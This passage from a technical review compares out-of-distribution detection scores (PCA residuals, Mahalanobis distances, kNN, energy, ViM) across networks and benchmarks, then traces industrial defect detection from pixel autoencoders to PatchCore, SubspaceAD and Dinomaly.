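| PCA residual, raw features | 52.01% | 44.86% | 45.19% | 87.77% | 57.46% |
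| Mahalanobis distance | 52.65% | 42.41% | 41.79% | 85.01% | 55.47% |

Both residual and distance scores drop from Textures to Places. The normalised PCA residual loses 24 points and kNN loses 21, while energy loses only 3. On this network, whether a score uses features, as residuals and distances both do, or logits matters more than whether it is a residual or a distance.

Normalising the features matters more than choosing between a residual and a distance score. The raw PCA residual and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance are two points apart on average, and both are far behind the two scores that use normalised features. The order among normalised scores depends on training. With standard training, the residual scores 83.86% and kNN 85.01%, while Shen and colleagues measured Mahalanobis++ at 88.14% on what appears to be the same network. With contrastive training, the order reverses, with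 the residual at 92.24%, kNN at 90.91% and Mahalanobis++ at 90.34%.

### Network and training recipe

Subtracting the energy score's AUROC from ViM's within the same set of experiments can show when the residual helps ViM. This cancels most of the differences between papers in checkpoints and image processing. The second row below uses results from Wang, Lu and colleagues, who introduced ClaFR, and the others use results from Fang and colleagues. All figures are in percentage points.

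| Network | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | −2.8 | −4.2 | −5.1 | +10.8 | −0.3 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | −9.6 | −4.8 | −2.6 | +3.8 | −3.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | −11.4 | −14.3 | −12.9 | +7.6 | −7.8 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | +1.9 | +1.6 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +1.9 |

On the three convolutional networks, the residual improves on energy for Textures and makes every other result worse. On the vision transformer, it improves every result slightly. Residuals can also help convolutional networks more broadly, since ViM beat energy on BiT, which is convolutional, on all four test sets that Wang and colleagues used in 2022. The ViT in the table also had much more pretraining data than the other three networks, so the difference in results could come from architecture, training or both.

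Changing only the training recipe can have a large effect. In Fang and colleagues' comparison of kNN on the standard and contrastive ResNet-50s, contrastive training improves performance by 8.4 points on iNaturalist, 7.9 on SUN and 9.0 on Places, but reduces it by 1.7 on Textures. The architecture and detector are the same, so much of the weakness on scenes and plants comes from how the network learned its features.

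In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) studied this question on a larger scale. They collected 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes, including adversarial training, contrastive learning, many kinds of data augmentation and longer training schedules. They ran 21 detectors on each model using the OpenOOD software. The eight test sets range from NINCO and SSB-Hard to handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

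Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at detecting OOD inputs only up to 76.19% accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe. Below that level, where most of the networks had adversarial training, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.38. Above it, the correlation is −0.08, which is statistically significant with so many results but so weak that average AUROC is better described as levelling off than falling.

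Detectors differ widely around these averages. When model accuracy rises above the baseline, ReAct and SCALE, which both modify activations before computing energy, decline markedly, while KL matching does not. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to strong regularisation, such as MixUp and CutMix, which train on blends of images. These methods compress the features, make them sparser and narrow the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD inputs overlap more. Scores that rely on the geometry or statistics of the features are comparatively stable.

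The study is less informative about residuals because ViM is the only one of the 21 detectors that uses a principal-subspace residual, and it also includes the energy score. Krumpl and colleagues also tuned the detectors' settings on a validation set that included OOD images, which a user would normally lack. The study does establish that "a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet" is not a sufficient description of a test. An earlier sign of this was that energy did no better than chance on Chen and colleagues' ResNet-50.

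### ImageNet objects in the test sets

Scores on Places may also be low because many of its images show ImageNet objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023) found such objects in 59.5% of Places images, compared with 25.6% of Textures images. Some of these images come from categories that mostly show ImageNet classes, such as "underwater", which is mainly coral reefs and scuba divers. Others include an ImageNet object incidentally, such as a plate next to a table knife.

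The effect on a benchmark is easy to calculate, because AUROC is an average over the OOD images. If a share $c$ of the test set shows ID objects, then

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-c)\,A_{\text{clean}} + c\,A_{\text{ID}}$$

where $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the AUROC on the images without ID objects and $A_{\text{ID}}$ is the AUROC on the others. Consider a detector that makes no mistakes under Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition. It separates the clean images perfectly and treats the rest like any other ID image, so $A_{\text{clean}}$ is 100% and $A_{\text{ID}}$ is 50%. Its AUROC on Places would be only 70%.

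On Places, ViM's 77.80% and energy's 82.86% are both higher than the ideal detector's score, which is possible only because both methods score many images containing ImageNet objects as unusual. Energy's lead over ViM could therefore come from recognising fewer of those objects. ViM also exceeds the ideal detector's 87% on Textures. Even if it separates the clean images there perfectly, its 96.74% implies an $A_{\text{ID}}$ of at least 87%. A user may want images with ImageNet objects flagged when they look unusual, since a close-up of zebra stripes looks little like an ordinary photograph of a zebra, but flagging them detects an unusual appearance rather than an unknown class.

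Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the effect by removing images with ID objects from samples of four test sets and scoring the rest with a vision transformer. On Places, FPR95 fell by 19.6 points for softmax confidence and 26.3 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Species, a collection of plants, animals and fungi in which 57% of the images showed ImageNet objects, it fell by 25.6 points for softmax confidence and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance improved more on all four sets. ID objects in a test set can therefore make a feature-based score look worse than it is compared with a logit-based score.

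They cannot account for the whole reversal, however. Bitterwolf and colleagues found an ImageNet object in only 2.5% of the iNaturalist images they checked, yet ViM still scores 2.8 to 11.4 points below energy on iNaturalist for all three convolutional networks in the table above. This comparison is fairly clean and shows the same reversal as the one on Places, which is hard to interpret.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested eleven detectors on many networks using NINCO, their hand-checked set. Many did not consistently beat softmax confidence. Pretraining on larger datasets generally helped, especially for feature-based detectors, but the kind of pretraining made a big difference. Many detectors, including some that did well on natural images, did poorly on simple synthetic ones.

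Newer benchmarks have the same problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked images from SSB-Hard, which OpenOOD and Krumpl and colleagues use as a near-OOD set, and found ImageNet objects in 41.6% of them. By the same formula, a detector that follows their definition perfectly would reach an AUROC of about 79% on this set.

### Rank tests across networks and shifts

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ran the most systematic comparison of residual scores with other feature-based scores. They note that OpenOOD had shown that the best detector varies by benchmark. For medical imaging, they cite OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 benchmark on which feature-based scores lead, and an earlier study in which no score beat softmax confidence for every kind of failure. They ask which property of a trained network predicts which score will work best.

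The study compares 22 scores, eleven computed from a network's outputs and eleven from its features. The feature-based scores include the PCA and kernel PCA reconstruction errors, ViM's residual by itself, ViM, NECO, and the Mahalanobis distance with and without normalisation. The study omits plain kNN, so it cannot show whether residuals beat nearest-neighbour distance.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use two networks, a VGG-13 convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned ViT. The ID datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and Tiny ImageNet. For each ID dataset, they sort six OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by measuring four distances from the ID data in CLIP's feature space and clustering the results. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is in the mid group for the CIFAR datasets but in the far group for Tiny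 ImageNet.

The performance measures are two versions of the area under the risk–coverage curve, which plots the failure rate among accepted inputs as the detector accepts more. A smaller area is better. The OOD comparisons use only correctly classified ID images, so that a detector isn't rewarded for rejecting ID images the classifier gets wrong.

A rank test then replaces the usual comparison of averages:

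1. Rank all 22 scores separately for each combination of OOD dataset, ID dataset, training method and measure.
2. Use the Friedman test to check whether the scores' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
3. Compare every pair of scores with Conover's test, and link two scores if their difference is not significant.
4. Find the sets of scores that are all linked to one another, and report the set that contains the best score as the top group.

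The results differ sharply between the two networks. In the table, CTM is the cosine of the angle between a feature and the nearest class's weight vector. fDBD measures how far a feature lies from the boundaries between its predicted class and the others, relative to its distance from the training mean. pNML is a score based on normalised maximum likelihood.

| Shift | VGG-13, most frequent in the top group | Fine-tuned ViT, in the top group |
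|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | PCA error, ViM, Mahalanobis++, NNGuide, largest logit and pNML, depending on the ID data |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA error, for three of the four ID datasets |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual, ViM, pNML |

Residual and reconstruction scores are in the top group for every kind of shift on the ViTs. On VGG-13, scores that measure alignment with a class or distance from a decision boundary overtake logit-based scores as the shift grows. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that this happens because distant OOD images can have unusually long feature vectors, which inflate the logits. CTM does not depend on the vector's length, and fDBD largely corrects for it.

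The results also depend on how the shifts are grouped. When they are split only into near and far, eight scores share the top group on far shifts for a ViT trained on CIFAR-100. When they are split into near, mid and far, kernel PCA stands out on mid shifts, and the residual and ViM stand out on far shifts.

A score's inclusion in a top group is stronger evidence than its exclusion, because the pairwise tests do not correct for the large number of comparisons. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier apply a correction, every original member stays in the group, but others may join. So the residual belongs among the best scores for distant shifts on these ViTs, but the study does not show that Mahalanobis++ is worse.

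The ranking also seems to depend on the scale of the classification task. On Fang and colleagues' ViT, fine-tuned on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Mahalanobis++ and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance (90.69%) both beat ViM and kernel PCA. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier find a similar pattern across 47 ImageNet models. Mahalanobis++ is the best single score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, while the ordinary Mahalanobis distance is best in 6%. On their smaller datasets, normalisation improves the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of cases on VGG-13 and 61% on the ViTs, but Mahalanobis++ rarely reaches the top group.

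### Subspaces for single classes

All the PCA residuals above use one subspace for the whole training set. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also fit a separate one to each class and measure the residual from the subspace of the predicted class $c$:

$$r_c(z) = (z-\mu_c) - U_cU_c^\top(z-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean feature of the class and $U_c$ holds the leading eigenvectors of the class's covariance. In the earlier example of two classes around $(10, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 10, 0)$, the feature $(5, 5, 0)$ had no residual from the shared plane. If the first class varies only along the first activation, the feature's residual from that class's line is $(0, 5, 0)$, which has length 5. The class-specific version can therefore flag a feature that lies between the classes.

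This improved the PCA reconstruction error in all 32 paired comparisons on VGG-13 and in 26 of 32 on the ViTs. The risk measure improved by an average of 38.6 and 11.6, respectively. These gains are very large, given that always using CTM on a related network was only 2.1 to 3.6 worse than using the best score for each case. The single-subspace version must have been far worse than the top scores on VGG-13, because the improvement put the PCA error in only two more top groups. On the ViTs, it went from one top group to three.

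The class-specific residual is also closer to a distance score. If it keeps no directions, $r_c$ is the feature minus the mean of the predicted class, and its length is the Euclidean distance to that mean. Keeping more directions moves the score from class distance toward subspace residual, and some of the class-specific residual's advantage probably comes from the class mean rather than the subspace.

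Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier projected VGG-13 features onto a single principal subspace, which deletes the residual, and then computed the Mahalanobis distance. The projection improved the distance score in 50 of 64 comparisons, by 24.1 on average. The discarded directions may still contain evidence, but the Mahalanobis distance divides by their tiny variances, and MacGregor and Kourti had warned that this mostly amplifies noise. The same projection also helped CTM, fDBD and NNGuide on VGG-13, in 70% to 80% of comparisons.

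### Can neural collapse predict the best score?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference between the two networks to neural collapse. One of their eight measures of collapse compares the matrix of class weights with the matrix of centred class means $M$, after scaling both to unit length:

$$\left\lVert \frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert_F} - \frac{M}{\lVert M\rVert_F}\right\rVert_F^2 = 2 - 2\cos(W, M)$$

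A value of 0 means that the weights and the means point in exactly the same directions, as full collapse requires, and a value of 2 means that they are unrelated. The averages are between 0.03 and 0.13 on VGG-13 and between 0.85 and 1.27 on the ViTs. These correspond to cosines of at least 0.93 on VGG-13 and at most 0.58 on the ViTs.

When the weights and class means agree, the angle between a feature and a class's weight vector is a good measure of how typical the feature is, which favours CTM. When they disagree, the shape of the training features contains information that the classifier's weights lack, and a residual or reconstruction error can use it. This explanation fits the results, but the ViTs also differ from VGG-13 in architecture and pretraining. The comparison includes neither a pretrained VGG-13 nor a ViT trained from scratch, so collapse could be the cause or just another consequence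 of those differences.

Within each type of network, the 22 scores tend to rank similarly on models with similar collapse measures, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.63 for the three ways of training VGG-13 and 0.70 for the ViTs. The correlation remains significant after controlling for performance on ID data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that only an experiment that varies the degree of collapse could show that it causes the change in ranking.

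They also tried using collapse to choose a detector without any OOD data. For each score, they fitted a logistic regression on the VGG-13 models to predict whether that score would be in the top group, using the eight measures as inputs. On unseen ResNet-18 models, the regressions shortlisted about eight scores per model. The table shows how much worse each option was than the best of the 22 scores, in units of the risk measure.

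| Shift | Always CTM | Best of a random shortlist | Best of the predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlist cuts the loss by 55% to 80% compared with CTM, the strongest fixed choice. A random shortlist of the same size achieves more than half of that improvement, because eight scores are likely to include a good one. The random shortlist is therefore the fair baseline, and the collapse measures still improve on it. Finding the best score on the shortlist would also take OOD data, which the method is meant to avoid.

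That advantage does not carry over to less closely related networks. On fine-tuned ViTs and on the 47 ImageNet models, random shortlists do about as well as predicted ones. On classifiers built on self-supervised features, the predictor fails for far shifts. For now, the predictor is useful for choosing between detectors for small convolutional networks.

### Baselines that differ between papers

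The same baseline can score very differently in different papers, which complicates comparisons between them. For kNN on Textures with a ResNet-50, Fang and colleagues report an AUROC of 97.07%, while Wang, Lu and colleagues report 85.87%. That 11-point gap is larger than most of the differences between detectors in this literature. Training is an obvious possible explanation, since the first figure comes from a standard network and the second from a contrastive one. Fang and colleagues also report results for a contrastive ResNet-50, so this explanation can be checked.

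| Test set | Fang and colleagues, standard | Fang and colleagues, contrastive | Wang, Lu and colleagues, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 86.47% | 94.89% | 95.16% |
| SUN | 80.72% | 88.63% | 89.45% |
| Places | 75.76% | 84.71% | 85.41% |
| Textures | 97.07% | 95.40% | 85.87% |

The two contrastive columns are within a point of each other on three test sets, so the networks are probably very similar or the same. Training accounts for only 1.7 points of the gap on Textures, and the other 9.5 are unexplained.

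A difference in Textures versions can't explain the gap alone. The two groups may have used different versions, since some studies leave out 480 of the dataset's 5,640 images. If Fang and colleagues used the smaller version, then by the averaging formula, adding the 480 images would lower the AUROC from 95.40% to 87.3%, still above 85.87%, even if every added image looked more familiar than all the ID images. If they used the larger version, the 480 images would need an AUROC of nearly 200% to produce the gap, but the maximum is 100%.

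A misprint is also unlikely. The average AUROC that Wang, Lu and colleagues print for kNN is 0.4 points higher than the average of the five entries in that row, so the row contains an error, but a two-point error in one entry would explain the difference. Their FPR95 on Textures is also much worse than Fang and colleagues' (45.58% against 15.55%), which is consistent with a result that really was weaker.

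The remaining possible explanation is a difference in settings. Wang, Lu and colleagues state that they kept each method's original hyperparameters, but they do not list the value of $k$ or describe the kNN search in detail. Any difference in settings would also have to affect Textures strongly while hardly changing the AUROC on the other three sets. The cause remains unknown, but the discrepancy matters because ClaFR's lead over kNN on Textures is 9.8 points with the baseline in its own paper and only 0.3 with Fang and colleagues' contrastive result.

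SSD, another feature-based detector, also has conflicting results. Its AUROC on SUN is 88.84% in Wang, Lu and colleagues' table and 73.10% in Fang and colleagues' table, both with contrastive ResNet-50s. Its two results on Textures differ by less than two points, so the Textures images themselves are probably not the cause of the discrepancy.

MobileNetV2 gives a cleaner comparison because both groups used officially released weights, though possibly from different releases.

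| Score and source | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM, Fang and colleagues | 77.47% | 70.24% | 68.26% | 92.65% |
| ViM, Wang, Lu and colleagues | 74.62% | 68.37% | 66.63% | 91.68% |
| Energy, Fang and colleagues | 88.91% | 84.50% | 81.19% | 85.03% |
| Energy, Wang, Lu and colleagues | 85.21% | 82.01% | 78.31% | 80.55% |
| Mahalanobis, Fang and colleagues | 81.00% | 83.66% | 83.63% | 33.06% |
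| Mahalanobis, Wang, Lu and colleagues | 29.26% | 22.77% | 26.01% | 74.05% |

The two sets of ViM results agree to within three points. Even the energy score, which has almost nothing to tune, differs by 2.5 to 4.5 points, so a lead of two or three points over a baseline copied from another paper means little. The Mahalanobis results are nearly reversed, and subtracting one set from 100% brings it within about ten points of the other on every test set. One group may have flipped the sign of the score, or the two may have used different versions of Lee and colleagues' method. In one table, Mahalanobis distance looks good at detecting scenes and useless on textures, and the other table shows the opposite.

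### Conditions and the scores they favour

Comparisons are therefore safest within a single set of experiments, as in the table below. NNGuide and ViM both use the logits as well as the features, so distances or residuals alone do not explain their good results.

| Condition | Scores favoured | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with standard training, textures | Normalised PCA residual, kNN and ViM, all at least ten points ahead of energy | Fang and colleagues |
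| The same network, scenes and plants | Energy over ViM, kNN and the normalised PCA residual | Fang and colleagues; ID objects distort the result on Places |
| ResNet-50 with contrastive training | Normalised PCA residual, narrowly ahead of kNN and Mahalanobis++ | Fang and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 with strong regularisation | Scores based on feature geometry or statistics over those that modify activations | Krumpl and colleagues |
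| VGG-13 on small datasets, near shifts | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier |
| VGG-13 on small datasets, mid and far shifts | CTM and fDBD | Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier |
| ViT fine-tuned on small datasets | Kernel PCA error for mid shifts; residual, ViM and pNML for far ones | Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier; no test of plain kNN |
| ViT fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K | NNGuide and Mahalanobis++ over ViM, kernel PCA and kNN | Fang and colleagues, mean AUROC on one network |
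| Many different ImageNet models | Mahalanobis++ most often, but in only about a third of cases | Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier |

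## How industrial defect detection moved from image reconstruction to pretrained features

In most of the image tests so far, the unfamiliar images show different kinds of things from the training images. Factory inspection requires finer distinctions, since a cracked bottle is still a bottle and may differ from a sound one only in a small patch. Manufacturers have plenty of images of sound products but few of defective ones, and they often don't know in advance which defects will occur. Developers therefore train detectors on images of sound products only. The detector has to identify defective products and, ideally, locate the defects, so it scores each pixel or patch to produce an anomaly map.

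### Pixel autoencoders on MVTec AD

*MVTec AD* (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019) introduced what became the standard benchmark. The benchmark has 5,354 images in 15 categories: ten objects, such as bottles, screws and transistors, and five textures, such as carpet and wood. The 3,629 training images show no defects. The test set has 467 images of defect-free products and 1,258 of defective ones, with 73 types of defect made by hand, including scratches, dents and missing parts. Bergmann and colleagues outlined all 1,888 defective regions pixel by pixel. Each category is a separate task with its own training set, ranging from 60 images of toothbrushes to 391 of hazelnuts.

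They tested two autoencoders, trained from scratch on each category. One scores a pixel by the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. The other uses structural similarity (SSIM), which compares a small window $p$ of the image with the window $q$ at the same place in the reconstruction:

$$\text{SSIM}(p,q) = \frac{(2\mu_p\mu_q+c_1)(2\sigma_{pq}+c_2)}{(\mu_p^2+\mu_q^2+c_1)(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_q^2+c_2)}$$

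Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{pq}$ the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

In a later dissertation, Bergmann reports that per-pixel comparison can do badly even when the reconstruction is only slightly inaccurate. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the reconstruction puts the edge of a black object on a white background one pixel too far left. The misplaced pixels along the edge have a squared error of 1, while a faint stain that changes brightness by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01.

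Bergmann and colleagues set the threshold using held-out images of defect-free products, raising it until the largest connected region above it was just smaller than the smallest defect they wanted to find. The table averages their results over categories. It also includes a "feature dictionary", an early method that uses a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to extract features from small image patches, reduces their dimension with PCA and groups them into ten clusters. Pixel AUROC treats every pixel as a separate input.

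| Method | Objects, sound accepted | Objects, defective detected | Textures, sound accepted | Textures, defective detected | Pixel AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, squared error | 91.6% | 55.9% | 64.0% | 64.6% | 81.7% |
| Autoencoder, SSIM | 89.9% | 36.6% | 53.0% | 73.6% | 86.9% |
| Feature dictionary | 85.6% | 18.0% | 77.0% | 54.4% | 78.1% |

Both autoencoders missed many defects, and on textures they also rejected many defect-free products. On leather, the squared-error version accepted only 6% of the defect-free images and the SSIM version accepted none. Blur was a typical cause of error, because neither autoencoder could reproduce the fine detail of tiles or zippers. On tiles, this led the squared-error version to flag defect-free areas all over the image.

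Some of the failures came from the threshold. On hazelnuts, the SSIM autoencoder had a pixel AUROC of 97% but detected only 7% of the defective images. Its scores ranked the pixels well, but the threshold chosen from defect-free images was much too high.

The first trial of pretrained features on this benchmark was not very successful, as the feature dictionary did worst on objects. Bergmann and colleagues attribute this to the method ignoring where on the object a patch comes from. Its PCA step, which keeps 95% of the variance, may also have hurt its performance.

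### Which principal components carry the defect signal

Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, obtained much better results by fitting a different model to pretrained features. They used EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, without changing its weights. At each of nine levels of the network, they averaged the activations over the whole image, fitted a single Gaussian to the sound images and scored new ones by Mahalanobis distance. With so few images per category, they had to stabilise the covariance matrix by mixing it with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

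$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\rho)\,\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{N}\,I$$

This pulls every variance towards the average, by an amount $\rho$ that a standard formula sets.

The distance, summed over the nine levels, had a mean AUROC of 95.2% for classifying whole images, compared with 81.8% for a pixel autoencoder in the same study. But a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data, reached only 78.1% on the same features. In a separate test, Euclidean distance to the mean reached 75.3%, scaling each feature by its own variance gave 79.5%, and the full Mahalanobis distance gave 94.8%. Pretrained features were therefore not enough unless the model also accounted for the correlations between them.

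Rippel and colleagues then tested which principal components matter for detecting defects by computing the Mahalanobis distance with only the components that have the most variance in defect-free images, or only those with the least. The table gives the mean AUROC for the network's best level and for the sum of all levels.

| Components kept | Best level | All levels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.7% | 94.8% |
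| Highest variance, 99% of the total | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Highest variance, 95% of the total | 87.1% | 82.2% |
| Lowest variance, 1% of the total | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Lowest variance, 0.01% of the total | 89.6% | 94.0% |

Most of the information useful for detecting defects is in the low-variance components. The components that account for the last 1% of the variance perform better than those that account for the first 99%. At the best level, even the components for the last 0.01%, about 16 of 272 dimensions, outperform those for the first 95%. The high-variance components still reach 93.4% by themselves.

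In process-monitoring terms, this experiment compares T-squared with a residual whose directions are scaled by their variances, and the residual performs better. The experiment does not test the residual's unscaled length. The result suggests that the feature dictionary discarded some of its best evidence by keeping only 95% of the variance.

Rippel and colleagues argue that a network trained only on defect-free products is unlikely to learn features that hardly vary among them, whereas a network trained on ImageNet already has such features. This would explain why autoencoders trained from scratch did poorly, although the researchers did not examine an autoencoder's learned features to check.

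The Gaussian model also gives a theoretical rejection threshold, but it rejected far too many sound products. When set to reject 0.3% of them, it rejected 13.5% with the smallest EfficientNet and 44.7% with EfficientNet-B4, even after the researchers added altered copies of the images to the training sets.

### PaDiM and PatchCore

Averaging features over a whole image can dilute a small defect, so PaDiM and PatchCore keep a separate feature for each patch. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, describe PaDiM as fitting a mean and covariance at every patch position and scoring by Mahalanobis distance.

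PaDiM therefore compares the top left corner of a new image only with the top left corners of the training images. This makes it sensitive to how the product lies in front of the camera. PatchCore, which Roth and colleagues introduced, removes the restriction by comparing each patch with stored patches from anywhere in the training images:

1. Take activations from two middle layers of a WideResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The last layers are more specialised for ImageNet's own classes and have lost more of the local detail.
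2. Average each position with its neighbours to get one feature per patch.
3. Store the features from all the sound images in a memory.
4. Reduce the memory, for example to 1% of its size, by repeatedly choosing the patch farthest from those already chosen.
5. Score each new patch by its distance to the nearest stored one, and base the image's score on the largest of these distances.

*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) still uses PatchCore as its baseline and puts the full memory at about 200,000 vectors for a typical category, with 784 patches per image. Choosing the farthest patch in step 4 keeps rare but normal patches that a random sample would probably miss. Taking the maximum in step 5 helps detect small defects. If 783 patches have a distance of 1 and one defective patch has a distance of 10, the average is only 1.01, but the maximum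 is 10.

Roth and colleagues also adjust the largest distance $s^*$ according to how isolated the nearest stored patch $m^*$ is:

$$s = \left(1-\frac{e^{\lVert z-m^*\rVert}}{\sum_{m\in\mathcal N_b(m^*)} e^{\lVert z-m\rVert}}\right)s^*$$

The sum runs over the $b$ stored patches nearest to $m^*$. If they are all about as close to the new patch $z$ as $m^*$ is, the factor is roughly $1-1/b$. If they are much farther from $z$, $m^*$ is itself a rare case, and the factor approaches 1.

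In 2021 PatchCore achieved an image-level AUROC of up to 99.6% on MVTec AD, with less than half the error of the next best method at the time. Researchers are still developing the design. For example, *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) adds covariance information.

### SubspaceAD and the return of the PCA residual

PaDiM and PatchCore both measure distance, but industrial inspection did not abandon reconstruction. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) returned to the plain PCA residual and applied it to patches. It takes its features from the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images, and keeps that model's weights fixed.

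The method starts with one, two or four images of defect-free products and makes 30 rotated copies of each. At a resolution of 672 by 672 pixels, each image yields 2,304 patches. Each patch's feature is the average of its activations over layers 22 to 28 of the network. PCA then keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance across all the patches. A new patch's score is its squared residual, and an image's score is the mean of the highest 1% of its patch scores, or about 23 patches.

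With one training image per category, the mean AUROC was 97.1% on MVTec AD and 93.2% on VisA, a newer dataset of 12 kinds of object. The choice of layers affected the results much more than the share of variance did. With four training images, using only the last layer lowered the VisA result from 94.1% to 89.3%. Any share of variance from 95% to 99% gave nearly the same results.

Keeping 100% of the variance lowered the one-image AUROC to 45.6% on MVTec AD and 35.3% on VisA. A subspace that contains every direction leaves no residual, so the detector could only rank rounding errors and would have failed wherever the anomalies lay. Lendering and colleagues nevertheless take the result as confirmation that anomalies lie mainly in the residual subspace. The experiment by Rippel and colleagues is better evidence for this claim because it scores the high-variance and low-variance directions separately.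 It also supports the claim, since SubspaceAD's residual consists of the low-variance directions that remain after 99% of the variance.

PCA also worked when the images used to fit it included defects. On MVTec AD, Lendering and colleagues fitted the subspace to the unlabelled test images, 73% of which show defects, and still reached an AUROC of 96.6%. Most patches are free of defects even in a defective image, and varied defects are unlikely to share a direction with enough variance for PCA to keep it. A production fault that repeats in every item would be harder to detect.

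Deciding whether to include rotated copies requires knowing the product. The researchers left them out for transistors, because a rotated transistor is a defect. Including them lowered the one-image AUROC for that category from 96.6% to 89.1%.

### Dinomaly and the reconstruction of features

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Dinomaly*, kept the encoder and decoder but changed what they reconstruct. A fixed DINOv2 network computes features from the image, a small bottleneck combines those from eight middle layers, and a trained decoder tries to reproduce them. At each patch $p$, the anomaly map is the average cosine distance between the original features $f_g$ and their reconstructions $\hat f_g$, taken over two groups of layers:

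$$A(p) = \frac12\sum_{g=1}^{2}\left(1-\frac{f_g(p)^\top \hat f_g(p)}{\lVert f_g(p)\rVert\,\lVert \hat f_g(p)\rVert}\right)$$

The cosine ignores feature length, which distorted several of the earlier reconstruction scores.

A single Dinomaly model covers every category in a dataset. This variety makes the usual weakness of autoencoders worse, because a decoder that has learned to reproduce many kinds of normal patch may reproduce defects too. Guo and colleagues use four measures against it:

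- Dropout randomly switches off activations in the bottleneck during training, so the decoder has to restore normal features from damaged ones.
- Linear attention spreads each patch's attention over the whole image. Ordinary attention can concentrate on the patch itself and simply copy it.
- The decoder has to match the sum of each group of layers, not every layer separately.
- The training loss reduces the influence of patches that the decoder already reconstructs well.

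On MVTec AD, these four measures together raised the mean AUROC from 98.41% to 99.60%, removing about three quarters of the remaining error. Dropout alone raised it to 99.06%. Matching groups of layers helped only in combination with dropout, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the task being too easy without noise.

Recent methods no longer reconstruct pixels. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports 99.9% on MVTec AD and 99.3% on VisA with a single model for all categories, and *SwinAD* (2026) reconstructs features at several stages of a network.

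### Whether the features or the model deserve the credit

Both the data being modelled (pixels or pretrained features) and the type of model (reconstruction, subspace or distance) changed between the 2019 autoencoders and these methods. The table, which reports image-level AUROC, helps to separate the two changes. AnomalyDINO compares patches with their nearest neighbours, as PatchCore does, but uses DINOv2 features. The PatchCore and Dinomaly results for full training sets come from Guo and colleagues, with one model per category, and the rest come from Lendering and colleagues.

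| Method | MVTec AD, 1 image | MVTec AD, 4 images | MVTec AD, all | VisA, 1 image | VisA, 4 images | VisA, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 83.4% | 88.8% | 99.1% | 79.9% | 85.3% | 94.7% |
| AnomalyDINO | 96.6% | 97.7% | 99.5% | 87.4% | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| SubspaceAD | 97.1% | 98.0% | 99.2% | 93.2% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| Dinomaly | no figure | no figure | 99.7% | no figure | no figure | 98.9% |

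With one training image, AnomalyDINO scores 13.2 points higher than PatchCore on MVTec AD and 7.5 points higher on VisA. Both use a nearest-neighbour approach, but with different networks. SubspaceAD replaces the distance with a residual and scores 0.5 points higher than AnomalyDINO on MVTec AD and 5.8 points higher on VisA. So most of the gain on MVTec AD comes from better features, while on VisA the residual seems to help nearly as much.

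Even that may overstate the residual's contribution. In a related test, Lendering and colleagues list AnomalyDINO with the smallest DINOv2 network, while SubspaceAD uses the largest, and they found that SubspaceAD performs better with larger networks. If the two methods' networks differ in the same way here, part of the residual's lead comes from the features.

With all the training images, the residual scores 0.3 points lower than nearest neighbours on MVTec AD and 0.6 points higher on VisA. Its clearer advantage is that it needs less storage. AnomalyDINO keeps about a million vectors per category on VisA, while SubspaceAD keeps only a mean and a set of directions. With one to four training images, scoring takes about the same time for both (74 and 80 milliseconds).

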